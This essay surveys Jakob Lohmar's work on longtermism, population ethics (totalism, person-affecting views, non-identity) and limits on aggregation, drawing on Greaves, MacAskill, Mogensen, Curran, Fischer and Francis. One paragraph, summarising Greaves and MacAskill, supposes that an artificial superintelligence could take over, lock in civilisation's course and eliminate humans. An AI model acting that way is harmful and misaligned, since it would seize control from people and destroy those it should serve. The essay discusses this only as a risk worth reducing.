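# Jakob Lohmar on Population Ethics and the Value of Humanity's Survival

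## Who Jakob Lohmar is and what the debate is about

Jakob Lohmar is a moral philosopher who writes about what people alive today owe to future generations, and about when many small benefits can outweigh one large benefit. Both subjects are closely related to population ethics, which studies choices that affect how many people will ever exist, or which people. Much of that field concerns three ideas. Totalism is the view that one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, which most philosophers take to imply that creating a happy person is not in itself good. The Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from totalism, is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Lohmar seems to have published nothing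 that defends or rejects any of the three, and the closest he has come is an informal forum comment about creating happy people.

Lohmar studied philosophy and some economics in Germany and helped organise the Bonn group of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Lohmar worked as a research assistant for a few semesters, which included teaching seminars on moral uncertainty, and then moved to Oxford to write a doctoral dissertation on longtermism. These details come from Lohmar's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site.

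Lohmar has published little. The earliest item is a one-paragraph abstract of the dissertation, *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts*, dated 6 July 2022 on the website of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. In it, Lohmar asks whether the morally best acts are the ones with the best effects on the far future. No finished thesis seems to be publicly available, so readers have only the plan of the argument. In 2024 Lohmar won the graduate category of the National Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics with an essay, *The Moral Importance of Low Welfare Species* (2024), on whether helping very many small animals could ever matter more than saving a human life. A longer version, *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025), was published in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* and appears to be Lohmar's only journal article so far.

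The rest are forum comments. Most are about how effective altruists should divide their attention among causes, and a few are about value, reasons and aggregation. They are quick replies to other people, and Lohmar often hedges in them. They are useful because they are the only record of Lohmar's views on some questions, but they should count for much less than arguments Lohmar has worked out for a journal.

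### Longtermism and the number of future people

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future have particular moral importance. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) roughly define it as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks of the present. People who urge us to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually have in mind decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists have in mind thousands or even millions of years.

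Lohmar points out in one comment that even the "strong longtermism" of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill is a claim about the best use of the next bit of money or effort. It does not imply that society should spend all its resources, or even half of them, on the far future.

Existential risks are the usual example of what longtermists would spend more on. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and Lohmar's abstract gives nuclear war and extreme climate change as possible sources. The case for caring so much about these risks rests on how large the future could be. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical size of the far future, which most plausibly comes from the number of individuals who might live in it. A large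 future could in principle contain just one galaxy-spanning individual, but the futures that longtermists usually hope for contain a great many people with good lives.

If humanity dies out next century, the people who would have lived in the century after that do not suffer, because they never exist. Whether their absence is a loss, and how large, depends on whether adding happy people makes the world better, which is a question in population ethics.

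### Ranking populations

Totalism gives the simplest answer: yes, in proportion to how happy they would be. On a scale of lifetime wellbeing, 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In world A, one million people live at level 80. In world B, one billion people live at level 0.1, so their lives are barely worth living. World A contains 80 million units of wellbeing and world B contains 100 million, so totalism implies that world B is better, although each life in it has one eight-hundredth of the wellbeing of a life in world A.

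The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. At level 0.1, any population above 800 million beats world A, and at level 0.01 the threshold is 8 billion. As long as the level is above zero, a large enough population will beat world A. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to found the field, named the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Many philosophers regard this conclusion as the main objection to totalism.

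It is hard to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting other implausible conclusions. Ranking populations by average wellbeing, for example, puts world A (80) far above world B (0.1), but it also implies that adding a person at level 70 to world A makes things worse, even if that person is delighted to be alive and nobody else is affected. And if everyone lives in torment at level −50, adding more people at −40 counts as an improvement. According to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Elliott Thornley's 2023 Oxford dissertation includes a dilemma for a wider family of "Archimedean" views, which roughly hold that adding enough good lives to a population can make it better than any other. Totalism is one of these views, so the problem is not limited to views that simply add up wellbeing.

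Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) opens with a slogan for such views from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be at welfare level 60, and nobody else would gain or lose. On totalism, the world is 60 units better if they have the child. On a person-affecting view, it is not better, because nobody is worse off if they stay childless, and they may do either. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes these views more generally as holding that the moral import of a person's welfare depends on whether that person exists now, or on whether that person will exist whatever we choose. Such views typically imply that, other things being equal, we are never required to raise the probability that extra people come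 into existence. Someone who holds such a view can still want to prevent extinction because it would probably kill people who are already alive, but the trillions who might follow them count for less or not at all.

Lohmar's forum comment concerns a milder version of Narveson's slogan, the view that we have more reason to make people happy than to make happy people. Lohmar grants that this is common sense, then describes a choice between using resources to double the happiness of someone who is already happy and using them to allow a second person to exist who would be as happy as the first is now. Suppose we create the second person, who has a happy life and is grateful for it. Intuitively, Lohmar thinks that this was the right decision and that making the first person even happier would not have been better. Thinking about the choice this way can lead Lohmar to find it intuitive that "we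 have more reason to make happy people than to make people happy", the reverse of the common-sense view.

In the comment, Lohmar clearly leans away from person-affecting views, but not all the way to totalism. If the first person is at level 50, the choice is between one life at 100 and two lives at 50. On totalism, these are equally good because the total is the same. Anyone who thinks there is *more* reason to create the second person needs a further idea, for example that the first 50 units in a life matter more than the next 50, and Lohmar offers none. A defender of person-affecting views would also object to the appeal to gratitude, since without the act of creation nobody would have existed to miss it. Lohmar introduces the exercise by saying that intuitions here are fragile and depend on the framing, which applies to this intuition too.

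Person-affecting views face a different difficulty when an act changes who will exist. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now, while she is ill, or wait three months until she has recovered. A child conceived now would have a life at level 40, while one conceived later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so be a different child, with a life at level 70. Waiting seems clearly better. Yet it is not better for the first child, who would then never exist, and if the woman does not wait, that child has a life worth living and no obvious ground for complaint. This is the non-identity problem. It also arises for any large policy on energy or transport, because such policies alter who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without the policy.

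Person-affecting theorists disagree about whether the woman may have either child, as "narrow" views hold, or must have the happier one if she has a child at all, as "wide" views hold. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against both. He argues that narrow views must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded version of the case, and that wide views go wrong when the agent makes two choices in succession. Thornley thinks one plausible upshot is that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century.

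Lohmar's published work discusses the non-identity problem once, in a footnote to the 2025 article. Large-scale improvements in farmed animals' conditions would probably change which animals are born, so reformers would be replacing worse-off animals with better-off ones, and no particular animal would gain. Lohmar allows that this could make a moral difference but warns against overstating it, because many policies that help humans, such as those that mitigate climate change, also change who will exist. A reader who thinks non-identity defeats the case for helping the animals should therefore think the same about climate policy, which few will want to do. Lohmar does not say how the problem should be solved.

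### Deciding whose benefits should prevail

In other hard cases, our choice affects how many people benefit but not who exists. In one, which the philosopher Alastair Norcross introduced in 1997, we can either save one person's life or relieve a huge number of other people of mild headaches. Lohmar uses this case to introduce the problem of aggregation, which is whether and when small benefits to many people together outweigh a large benefit to one.

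On full aggregation, enough small benefits always outweigh a large one. If saving a life is worth 80 units and relieving a headache 0.001, then relieving 80,000 headaches is worth as much as saving the life, and relieving 100,000 is worth more. Norcross accepts this kind of result. At the other extreme, John Taurek argued in 1977 that the number of people affected does not matter at all. Lohmar finds this highly implausible because it implies that if we should save a life rather than prevent one case of constant paralysis, we should also save the life rather than prevent a billion such cases.

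Limited aggregation, which some philosophers call partial aggregation, lies in between. Steuwer's *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* defines it as the view that we may aggregate harms and benefits only when they are relevant to one another. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, says that a large number of somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can. On this view, enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, but headaches never do. A benefit is relevant to a larger benefit for another individual if it can outweigh that larger benefit when enough individuals receive it. The view fits most people's reactions well, but its defenders must explain what makes a benefit relevant, which is the question of Lohmar's 2025 article.

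The headache case resembles the Repugnant Conclusion in that a vast number of tiny amounts outweighs something that seems far more important. But the headache case is a conflict between people who each stand to lose something, while worlds A and B might have no inhabitants in common, in which case nobody in either world would be worse off because the other did not come about. Solving one problem therefore does not settle the other. Someone with a person-affecting view can add up headaches without limit, since every headache belongs to a person who exists anyway. A totalist can hold that relieving enough headaches would produce the better outcome but that we ought to save the life anyway, provided that what we ought to do doesn't depend only on which outcome is best.

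Lohmar takes this last possibility seriously. In another comment, Lohmar says that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has a good objection to the principle that very high stakes settle what we should do. Mogensen's objection is that full aggregation is true of how good outcomes are but arguably not of our reasons for action, so we might have only fairly weak reason to perform an act with superb consequences. Agreeing with this does not amount to endorsing totalism, because even someone who thinks that benefits add up without limit still has to decide whether bringing a person into existence is a benefit.

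Lohmar's prize essay and journal article both belong to this second debate, about whose benefits should prevail. The debate bears on future people because limits on aggregation threaten longtermism as much as person-affecting views do. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with plausible scepticism about aggregation in our reasons for action, however much good long-term projects may do in expectation. Wilkinson takes the other side in *How to neglect the long term*, a paper on which Lohmar gave comments. It presents a series of impossibility results, each showing that people who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people must give up something they would want to keep. Wilkinson suspects that this is worse than accepting longtermism, and that critics would do better to dispute factual claims about what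 anyone can do for the far future.

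## Why humanity's survival might matter most, and what could outweigh it

According to the abstract published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Lohmar planned first to argue, in line with the existing literature, that the morally best acts are those with the best effects on the far future, and then to challenge that argument.

### Acts, outcomes and obligations

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend two claims that are close to Lohmar's thesis but differ from it. The first, about value, is that in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is near the best overall is also near the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The second, about obligation, is that we ought to choose such an option in these decisions. They count everything after some distant date, say 100 years from now, as the far future,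 and they judge options by their prospects given what we know when we choose.

Lohmar's thesis is about how morally good an act is. An act can be morally best without being a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger is morally better than keeping it, but few people think we are obliged to do it. An act can also be morally best without having the best outcome. Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport but could do slightly more good by helping a stranger move house. Many people would say that keeping the promise is better. So even if effects on the far future determine which outcomes are best, they may not determine which acts are best or which are duties.

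A forum comment by Lohmar on *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, suggests why Lohmar might have chosen this question. Lohmar complains that moral philosophers separate questions of value from "deontic" questions, and then read "deontic" so narrowly that they miss more interesting questions. People who reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right, can then tell themselves that value is a matter for consequentialists, and that they can ignore the far future because nobody is obliged to serve it.

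### How the numbers favour the far future

Lohmar's case for the thesis starts from the huge number of people who could live in the far future. We can affect whether they exist and how well their lives are likely to go, so we can do much more good in expectation (weighting each possible result by its probability) by targeting the far future. Lohmar's example is reducing existential risk, because an existential catastrophe would prevent any potential future generation from having good lives.

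Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on these steps. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as other mammal species, they expect about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious digital beings exist. Very large possible populations dominate this kind of average, even when they are unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if we expected 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years would make the expected number about 100 times larger.

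A large future matters to our choices only if we can affect it, and the effects of most acts fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world last. Humanity will not evolve again if it dies out, and if it survives the next few centuries it may well survive for a very long time. Anything that makes extinction less likely therefore has effects that don't fade.

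They compare several ways of spending $100, with malaria bednets as the benchmark for doing good in the near future. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The other figures are expected future lives, or benefits of equivalent value, and depend on how many future people we expect.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
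| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10¹⁴ future people, preparing for pandemics does slightly worse than bednets and looking for more asteroids does far worse. Only reducing AI risk is estimated to do clearly better than bednets, and that estimate has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would avert 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists. So the claim that the far future comes first depends heavily on either a very large number of future people or rough guesses about AI.

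### Adding lives and improving lives

These sums also depend on the assumption that an extra happy life makes the world better. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive now and prevent 1 trillion future people from existing. One act would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. An alternative would save 1,000 people for certain.

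On totalism, if all these lives are equally good, cutting the risk is worth about 10,000 future lives (1 trillion divided by 100 million) plus 80 present ones, about ten times as much as the rival act achieves. On a view that gives no weight to creating lives, only the 80 present lives count, and the rival act is more than twelve times better. The two views rank the acts in opposite ways even though the probabilities and deaths are the same on both. Someone with a person-affecting view could favour reducing the risk only if the act cut it by more than 1 in 8 million.

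Greaves and MacAskill accept this point. In a 2019 draft of the same paper, they describe the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad as "relatively fragile" to differences between reasonable moral views. Person-affecting views are one difficulty for the claim, but someone could also think that bad lives count for more than equally good ones, or doubt that the average future life will be worth living.

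For this reason, much of their argument concerns improving lives in a future that will contain many people anyway. In one example from the draft, they suppose a 1% chance that a world government forms in the next century, and that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that this improvement lasts until civilisation ends. With 10¹⁵ future people, a donation of $10,000 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. This argument does not assume that creating happy people is good.

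The main example in the 2021 version is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain. Greaves and MacAskill worry that such a system, or a dictator who controls one, could fix the course of civilisation for as long as it lasts. The example is not purely about improving lives that will exist anyway, because a system that took over might eliminate humans and fill the future with AI workers. The population would then stay large only if those AIs count morally, which Greaves and MacAskill think they plausibly would. Anyone who disagrees should treat such a takeover as another form of extinction. Preventing a permanent dictatorship over human beings is a clearer example of improving lives that will exist anyway.

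Improving future lives runs into the non-identity problem, though, because a policy big enough to change the far future will also change who is born. Suppose a trillion people will live at level 50 if we do nothing, and a trillion different people at level 60 if we act. Greaves and MacAskill point out that on a narrow person-affecting view we can't compare these futures, because they contain different people, and they think this makes narrow views implausible. A wide view typically pairs the people in one future with people in the other and compares each pair, so it ranks the level-60 future higher, as totalism does.

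The case for improving lives therefore depends less on totalism than the case for adding lives does, but it still requires that one future can be better than another without being better for anyone in particular. Wide views allow this, but they face the difficulties Thornley raises about cases where someone makes two choices in a row.

### Special obligations and very high stakes

Lohmar's challenge does not dispute these claims about value. Lohmar writes in the abstract that we may have special obligations to present people and to the next generation because of our personal relations to them. If so, it might be morally best overall to focus on problems such as extreme poverty, even if we could do more good by targeting the far future.

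Most people accept something similar within families. A parent who can save either their own child or two strangers may save the child, and many would think worse of a parent who didn't. It is less clear that this extends to extreme poverty. A donor in Berlin has no personal relationship with a farmer in Malawi, and sharing a century with someone is a much weaker connection than being their parent. Lohmar's abstract doesn't explain how the obligation would extend to such strangers. Floris (2026) asks whether distant future people already have a moral status that gives us duties to them, and whether those duties are as strong as the ones we have to each other. If they are weaker, present people could have priority whether or not we have any personal relation to them.

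The number of possible future people is also a problem for the appeal to special obligations. Suppose that, in the example above, our obligations multiply the importance of each present life. Saving 1,000 people becomes the better act once a present life counts about eleven times as much as a future one, which is a lot but not absurd. With 10²⁴ possible future people instead of a trillion, a present life would have to count about 11 trillion times as much. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible partiality towards our contemporaries is strong enough to undermine longtermism. To outweigh numbers like these, special obligations probably have to do something other than make present lives count for more.

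Greaves and MacAskill also have a general reply to people who aren't consequentialists. They say we ought to choose an option that is close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, doing so violates no serious moral constraint, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. We accept this in emergencies such as war, when people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Their principle mentions constraints, which forbid us to harm people, and prerogatives, which permit us to favour ourselves, but not special obligations, which *require* us to help particular people. Lohmar could therefore accept the principle as stated and still deny that it covers the choice between reducing poverty and benefiting the far future. But it would be odd if high stakes could override so much of ordinary morality but not these obligations.

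In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the idea that high stakes settle what we ought to do. He uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which a man called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match. If viewers' enjoyment adds up, then with enough viewers it is better for the match to go on, and we can raise the value at stake as high as we like by adding more. Many people still think we should rescue Jones however many are watching.

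Cases like this support the objection Lohmar praises in the forum comment. They are weaker evidence that longtermists are wrong, because longtermists hope to give future people much more than an hour of football. Whether a tiny *chance* of a large benefit should count as trivial is a separate dispute about aggregation, and Mogensen does not think the case against longtermism depends on it.

For Mogensen, the central issue is non-identity. In his version of the delayed-conception case, Hiroko can have a blind child now or wait a year and have a sighted one. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well and agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that Hiroko is obliged to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if the only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if the only alternative were having the sighted one. Someone who thinks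 it is wrong to choose the blind child over the sighted one has to explain why, and Mogensen finds no satisfactory explanation.

One child's sight matters much less than the whole future, so Mogensen tests whether the size of the stakes makes a difference by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice again and again. If it is permissible not to wait once, it is presumably permissible not to wait every time, even though the total loss grows without limit. Mogensen adds that our intuition in favour of waiting is strongest when one child would fall below some standard of normal human life. People in the far future will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their lives is more like choosing a child with exceptional abilities over one with ordinary abilities, which few people regard as a duty.

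Mogensen borrows a distinction between reasons to explain how so much value could fail to create an obligation. Some reasons require us to act, while others only justify acts that would otherwise be wrong. On the view Mogensen sketches, the goodness of a life we could create only justifies creating it. So a couple may have a child despite the burden on their other children, but they don't have to. A version of the view adds that we do have to avoid creating miserable lives. It still permits humanity to continue, although some future lives will be miserable, because the good lives help to justify the bad ones.

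If Mogensen is right, his view casts doubt on Greaves and MacAskill's claim about obligation but not on Lohmar's thesis. Mogensen grants that we have *more* moral reason to choose the better future, which is compatible with that choice being morally best. But if we have a special obligation to help people in poverty and only a justifying reason to help future people, we might be permitted to help future people instead, and it is hard to say which act would then be morally better.

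Chappell discusses the gap between duty and moral goodness in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a reply to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who argues that our duty to help others is limited and leaves us free to choose whom to help. Chappell answers that good people want to do more than duty demands, so they will care about the stakes anyway. In the discussion below the post, Lohmar suggests that someone could prefer the outcome of one act and still think they ought to perform another without being confused, though Lohmar calls this a weird view. Chappell objects that such a person would be hoping to fail at what they ought to do. Lohmar agrees that this would be strange and promises to think more about it.

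The exchange matters for Lohmar's challenge. If fighting poverty is morally best but a safer future would be the better outcome, we need to know what to hope for. One answer is that, all things considered, we should prefer a world where people meet their special obligations, even if it contains less wellbeing.

### Choosing between moral theories

Lohmar's forum profile lists moral uncertainty as one of the dissertation's two focuses. The abstract ends with the question of whether it is morally best overall to do what has the best effects on the far future, given that we don't know which moral reasons there are or how strong they are. Lohmar doesn't seem to have published an answer.

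In the invented example, suppose you are 20% confident in totalism and 80% confident in a view that gives no weight to creating lives. If you act on the theory you find most likely, you save the 1,000 people. If you instead average the values the two theories assign, weighted by your confidence in each, cutting the extinction risk scores 2,080 (20% of 10,080 plus 80% of 80), while saving 1,000 people scores 1,000. By this method, you should cut the risk even though you think totalism is probably false.

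The average assumes that saving a present life is worth the same amount on both theories, but neither theory implies this. If saving a present life matters five times as much on the person-affecting view as on totalism, the scores become 2,336 for cutting the risk and 4,200 for saving the 1,000 people, so the answer reverses. Another method is to rescale the theories so that the gap in value between the two acts is equally large on each. The more probable theory then determines the answer again. How you scale the theories can therefore change the answer while your confidence in each stays the same.

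This problem gets worse when the future could be very large. If there could be 10²⁴ future people and we compare moral theories on a common scale, a one-in-ten-trillion confidence in totalism would be enough to favour cutting the risk. Special obligations can have the same effect in the other direction. If a theory gives them absolute priority over any amount of good, and we represent that priority as infinite value, even slight confidence in that theory would decide the matter in favour of present people.

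## Whether small chances of helping future people can count

The expected-value case for reducing existential risk adds up a tiny chance of benefit across a huge number of people. Someone who accepts limited aggregation may not allow this. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, perhaps no number of one-in-a-million chances of rescue can either. If so, no number of future people can make reducing existential risk more urgent than saving a few patients today.

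Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that longtermists have neglected this problem compared with non-identity. In one of Heikkinen's cases, which involves no risk, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can either save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over the coming centuries. Limited aggregation implies that she should save the life. Longtermists can reply that they want to prevent catastrophes in which each person would lose a great deal, not cure minor ailments. The harder question is therefore what to do when the loss is large but the chance of preventing it is small.

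### Curran's argument

Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. A catastrophe could kill all 100 million people in a country, and the research would help cut its probability from one in a million to five in ten million. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment. Curran argues that anyone sceptical about aggregation should still choose the treatment.

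The ex ante view discounts a person's claim to help by how unlikely the act is to benefit them. Each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival, while each citizen gains a one-in-two-million chance of survival. Comparing people one at a time therefore clearly favours the patients. Limited aggregation could still favour the citizens, but only if their claims are relevant to the patients' claims.

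Curran tests this by asking what someone may refuse to sacrifice, an idea she takes from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. In the example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses, there is a tiny risk that a car he can't see will kill him, but it would be wrong for him to stay where he is and put his own small risk ahead of the child's large one. Curran infers that small risks of death are not relevant when weighed against large ones, so the citizens' claims don't count.

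This test is less convincing when many people run the risk together. Suppose we could save the child only by exposing a billion people to independent one-in-a-million risks of death. Perhaps each of them would have a duty to accept that risk if no one else faced it. But it is hard to believe that we should save the child when about a thousand of them would die as a result.

The ex post view looks more promising for longtermists. It assesses claims by what people would gain or lose in each possible outcome, whoever they turn out to be. If each citizen faced an independent risk, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then justify his choice to the ten patients by pointing to the 50 people who would die if he treated the patients instead. But the catastrophe Curran describes kills either everyone or no one, so no possible outcome has 50 deaths. Arthur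 is almost certain that nobody will die because he treats the patients. Curran divides each of the 100 million possible claims against death by two million, and claims that small again seem irrelevant to the patients' claims.

"Ex post" views differ most over risks that people share. Steuwer describes a version that considers only the claim of the person who would be worst hit in each outcome. On this view, a small risk of killing everyone produces one heavily discounted claim, and if the risk is small enough, we should cure sore throats instead, no matter how many people might die. Curran's version avoids this by counting every potential victim's claim, but it discounts the claims before testing whether they are relevant.

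Someone could instead judge relevance before discounting. The citizens' claims against death would then be relevant, and after discounting they would add up to 50 lives against ten. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that saves many travellers time but creates a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. On this order, the islander's claim against death makes the travellers' convenience irrelevant, so we are never permitted to open the route. Curran thinks that would make the theory unworkably cautious.

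She allows some exceptions. Leaving money in trust might affect the future with high probability, and people who would otherwise be very badly off might have stronger claims. She also accepts that some readers will take the conflict as evidence against limits on aggregation. She thinks that a plausible theory should at least permit us to prepare for natural disasters, and that perhaps no theory can consistently permit this while also forbidding us to let one person die so that many can avoid a delay.

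### Lohmar's exchange with Bob Fischer

Bob Fischer presents a similar challenge in *If contractualism, then AMF*, part of a Rethink Priorities series on whether expected value supports putting existential risk first. Contractualism is the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Fischer argues that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, and so only a tiny claim to our help, while we can be highly confident of helping some of the world's poorest people a great deal.

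In a comment on the post, Lohmar agrees that the ex ante view disfavours work on existential risk, but doubts that it favours bednets. If a bednet programme will save one child in 10,000 and nobody knows which one, each child's claim is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. If we could certainly give a needy neighbour a benefit worth a hundredth of a life, the neighbour's claim would be 100 times as strong. Lohmar suggests that on the ex ante view we should perhaps spend our money on needy people we know, or on small communities, even if it does far less good there.

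Lohmar's main objection is that the ex ante view is false. Suppose we can save either one identified person or a million people whom a lottery will draw from the world's 8 billion. If we choose the million, they will definitely be saved. But before the draw, each of the 8 billion has only a one in 8,000 chance of being among them, so the identified person has a claim 8,000 times as strong as anyone else's. On the ex ante view, we should save the identified person and let the million die. Lohmar adds that the identified person might only be about to lose a finger. If a finger matters one hundredth as much as a life, that person's claim is still 80 times as strong as anyone else's.

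Lohmar doesn't know of anyone who accepts this result, and admits to being less confident if someone did. Steuwer seems to accept something close to it. Francis reports in a footnote that *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) appears to defend the ex ante verdict in such a case, provided that the lottery is truly random and not just one whose fixed result we don't know. Steuwer argues, among other things, that we could describe the choice as leaving a much larger group with small risks, so describing it as letting many people die already assumes the ex post view. Francis answers that both descriptions are true. With a million deaths at stake, that answer seems right, and one defender should not lower Lohmar's confidence by much.

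Most defenders of the ex ante view say instead that it captures only some of our moral reasons. The philosopher Johann Frick, for example, adds reasons to promote people's wellbeing, which can favour the larger group. Lohmar doubts that anyone has worked out a plausible view of this kind. He also thinks such a view would have much weaker implications, because it would give only one reason among several against work on existential risk, and the others might outweigh it.

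Fischer has three main replies. The first is that every moral theory has horrible problems, so a bad implication is not enough to dismiss one. The second is that Fischer's argument is meant to complement Curran's. If her argument against the ex post case for prioritising existential risk succeeds, and Fischer's against the ex ante case does too, then the choice between the two views matters less. The third is that the ex ante view favours the identified person only if other things are equal, which they often aren't. For instance, people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts.

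Lohmar is sympathetic to the general point about moral theories but thinks this problem is "as close to a 'knock-down argument' as it gets". For Lohmar, it is enough that the view would give the wrong answer in *some* possible circumstances. Lohmar concedes that an ideal analysis under moral uncertainty should include ex ante contractualism, but would give it no more than negligible weight and fears that people give it too much. Lohmar thinks it would be better for now to leave it out than to overrate it.

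Fischer's first reply has some force, because a theory can be wrong about strange cases and still be a decent guide to ordinary ones. But the ex ante view goes wrong about the million people for the same reason that it disfavours work on existential risk. On this view, a claim gets weaker as the chance of benefit is spread over more people. If that feature gives an absurd answer in the lottery, we have little reason to trust it about the future.

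Other readers raised a problem about timing. Suppose a lottery will pick one person to sacrifice for everyone else's benefit. Taking part may be in everyone's interest beforehand, but once we know who has lost, we can't justify the sacrifice to that person. Frick's solution requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable when we take it. Lohmar objects that this requirement could forbid a procedure that is in everyone's interest at the start, and so abandons what Lohmar finds most attractive about the ex ante view.

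### How a small risk can stay relevant

Refuting the ex ante view with the lottery case doesn't refute Curran's ex post argument, because in the lottery we are certain to save a million people, whereas Arthur's research will almost certainly save nobody. Lohmar accepts that the ex post view Curran discusses is also hard to reconcile with reducing existential risk, but finds it only slightly more plausible than its ex ante rival and thinks aggregation can be limited in better ways. As initial support, Lohmar suggests that small chances of much better future lives give rise to more significant claims than mild headaches or the pleasure of watching part of a football match.

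Whether this is true depends on how we measure significance. If saving a life is worth as much as relieving 80,000 headaches, as in the earlier example, then the expected value of a one-in-two-million chance of saving a life is only that of relieving a twenty-fifth of a headache. So for risks as small as the one Arthur can remove, Lohmar needs a view on which the size of the possible loss matters separately from its probability.

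Lohmar does not give such a view in the comment but mentions a paper by Tomi Francis, then unpublished, that reaches similar results. In the 2024 version, Francis asks whether we should save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis argues from an easier case that we should remove the risk.

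In the easier case, a lottery will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and we can save either them or one Californian, Ted. Surely we should save the 800. Yet each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand risk of being chosen, so claims against such small risks must be relevant to Ted's claim against certain death. Francis then assumes that the relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many other people the same act would help. If so, a New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if nobody else were in the lottery, or if the risks were tied together so that either all the New Yorkers die or none do, as in the choice between the New Yorkers and the Texans.

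Curran would presumably reject Francis's assumption, since on her view it matters whether we can expect to save anybody. Francis defends it with another lottery. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, one of which is fatal, and we can either stop the draw or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Someone will almost certainly die if the draw goes ahead, so on ex post views the broken fingers are irrelevant. Now suppose that only Bill holds a ticket. We may obviously prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Yet Bill's risk is the same as when the others also hold tickets. Francis objects that, on ex post views, the presence of other people changes which claims are relevant, although limits on aggregation were supposed to come from comparing individuals one by one.

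To make this work, Francis separates three senses of a claim's strength. The first is how much the claim adds to the total once we count it, and the second is its power to make other claims irrelevant. Francis proposes that both depend on the expected loss. The third is the claim's ability to stay relevant when it competes with a stronger one, which Francis bases on the most the person could lose, with no discount for probability.

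This view favours the research in Arthur's choice. Each citizen could lose their life, so each claim is relevant, and together the claims add up to 50 lives against ten. The view also handles Curran's flight path, where the islander's claim is relevant but the expected loss is so small that it can't exclude the travellers' claims, and a large enough saving of time can justify the route. Curran's objection therefore works against judging relevance first and discounting later, but not against Francis's proposal.

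The proposal has an unwelcome result of its own. Suppose someone will kill a randomly chosen Californian, and we can prevent either that death or a migraine for everyone in Texas. On the proposal, each Californian's risk of death is too small to stop the migraines from counting, so we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks that no adequate theory of limited aggregation can have this implication.

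Francis responds with the example of air pollution, which killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. Making in-flight entertainment systems accounts for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, these systems cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we must stop making them, but that conclusion would be much more plausible if they killed a few people we could name in advance. This is a fair point about how people react, though it may only show that we don't think hard enough about deaths from pollution. Francis admits that readers who insist on preventing the random death may have to give up the assumption that supports the argument.

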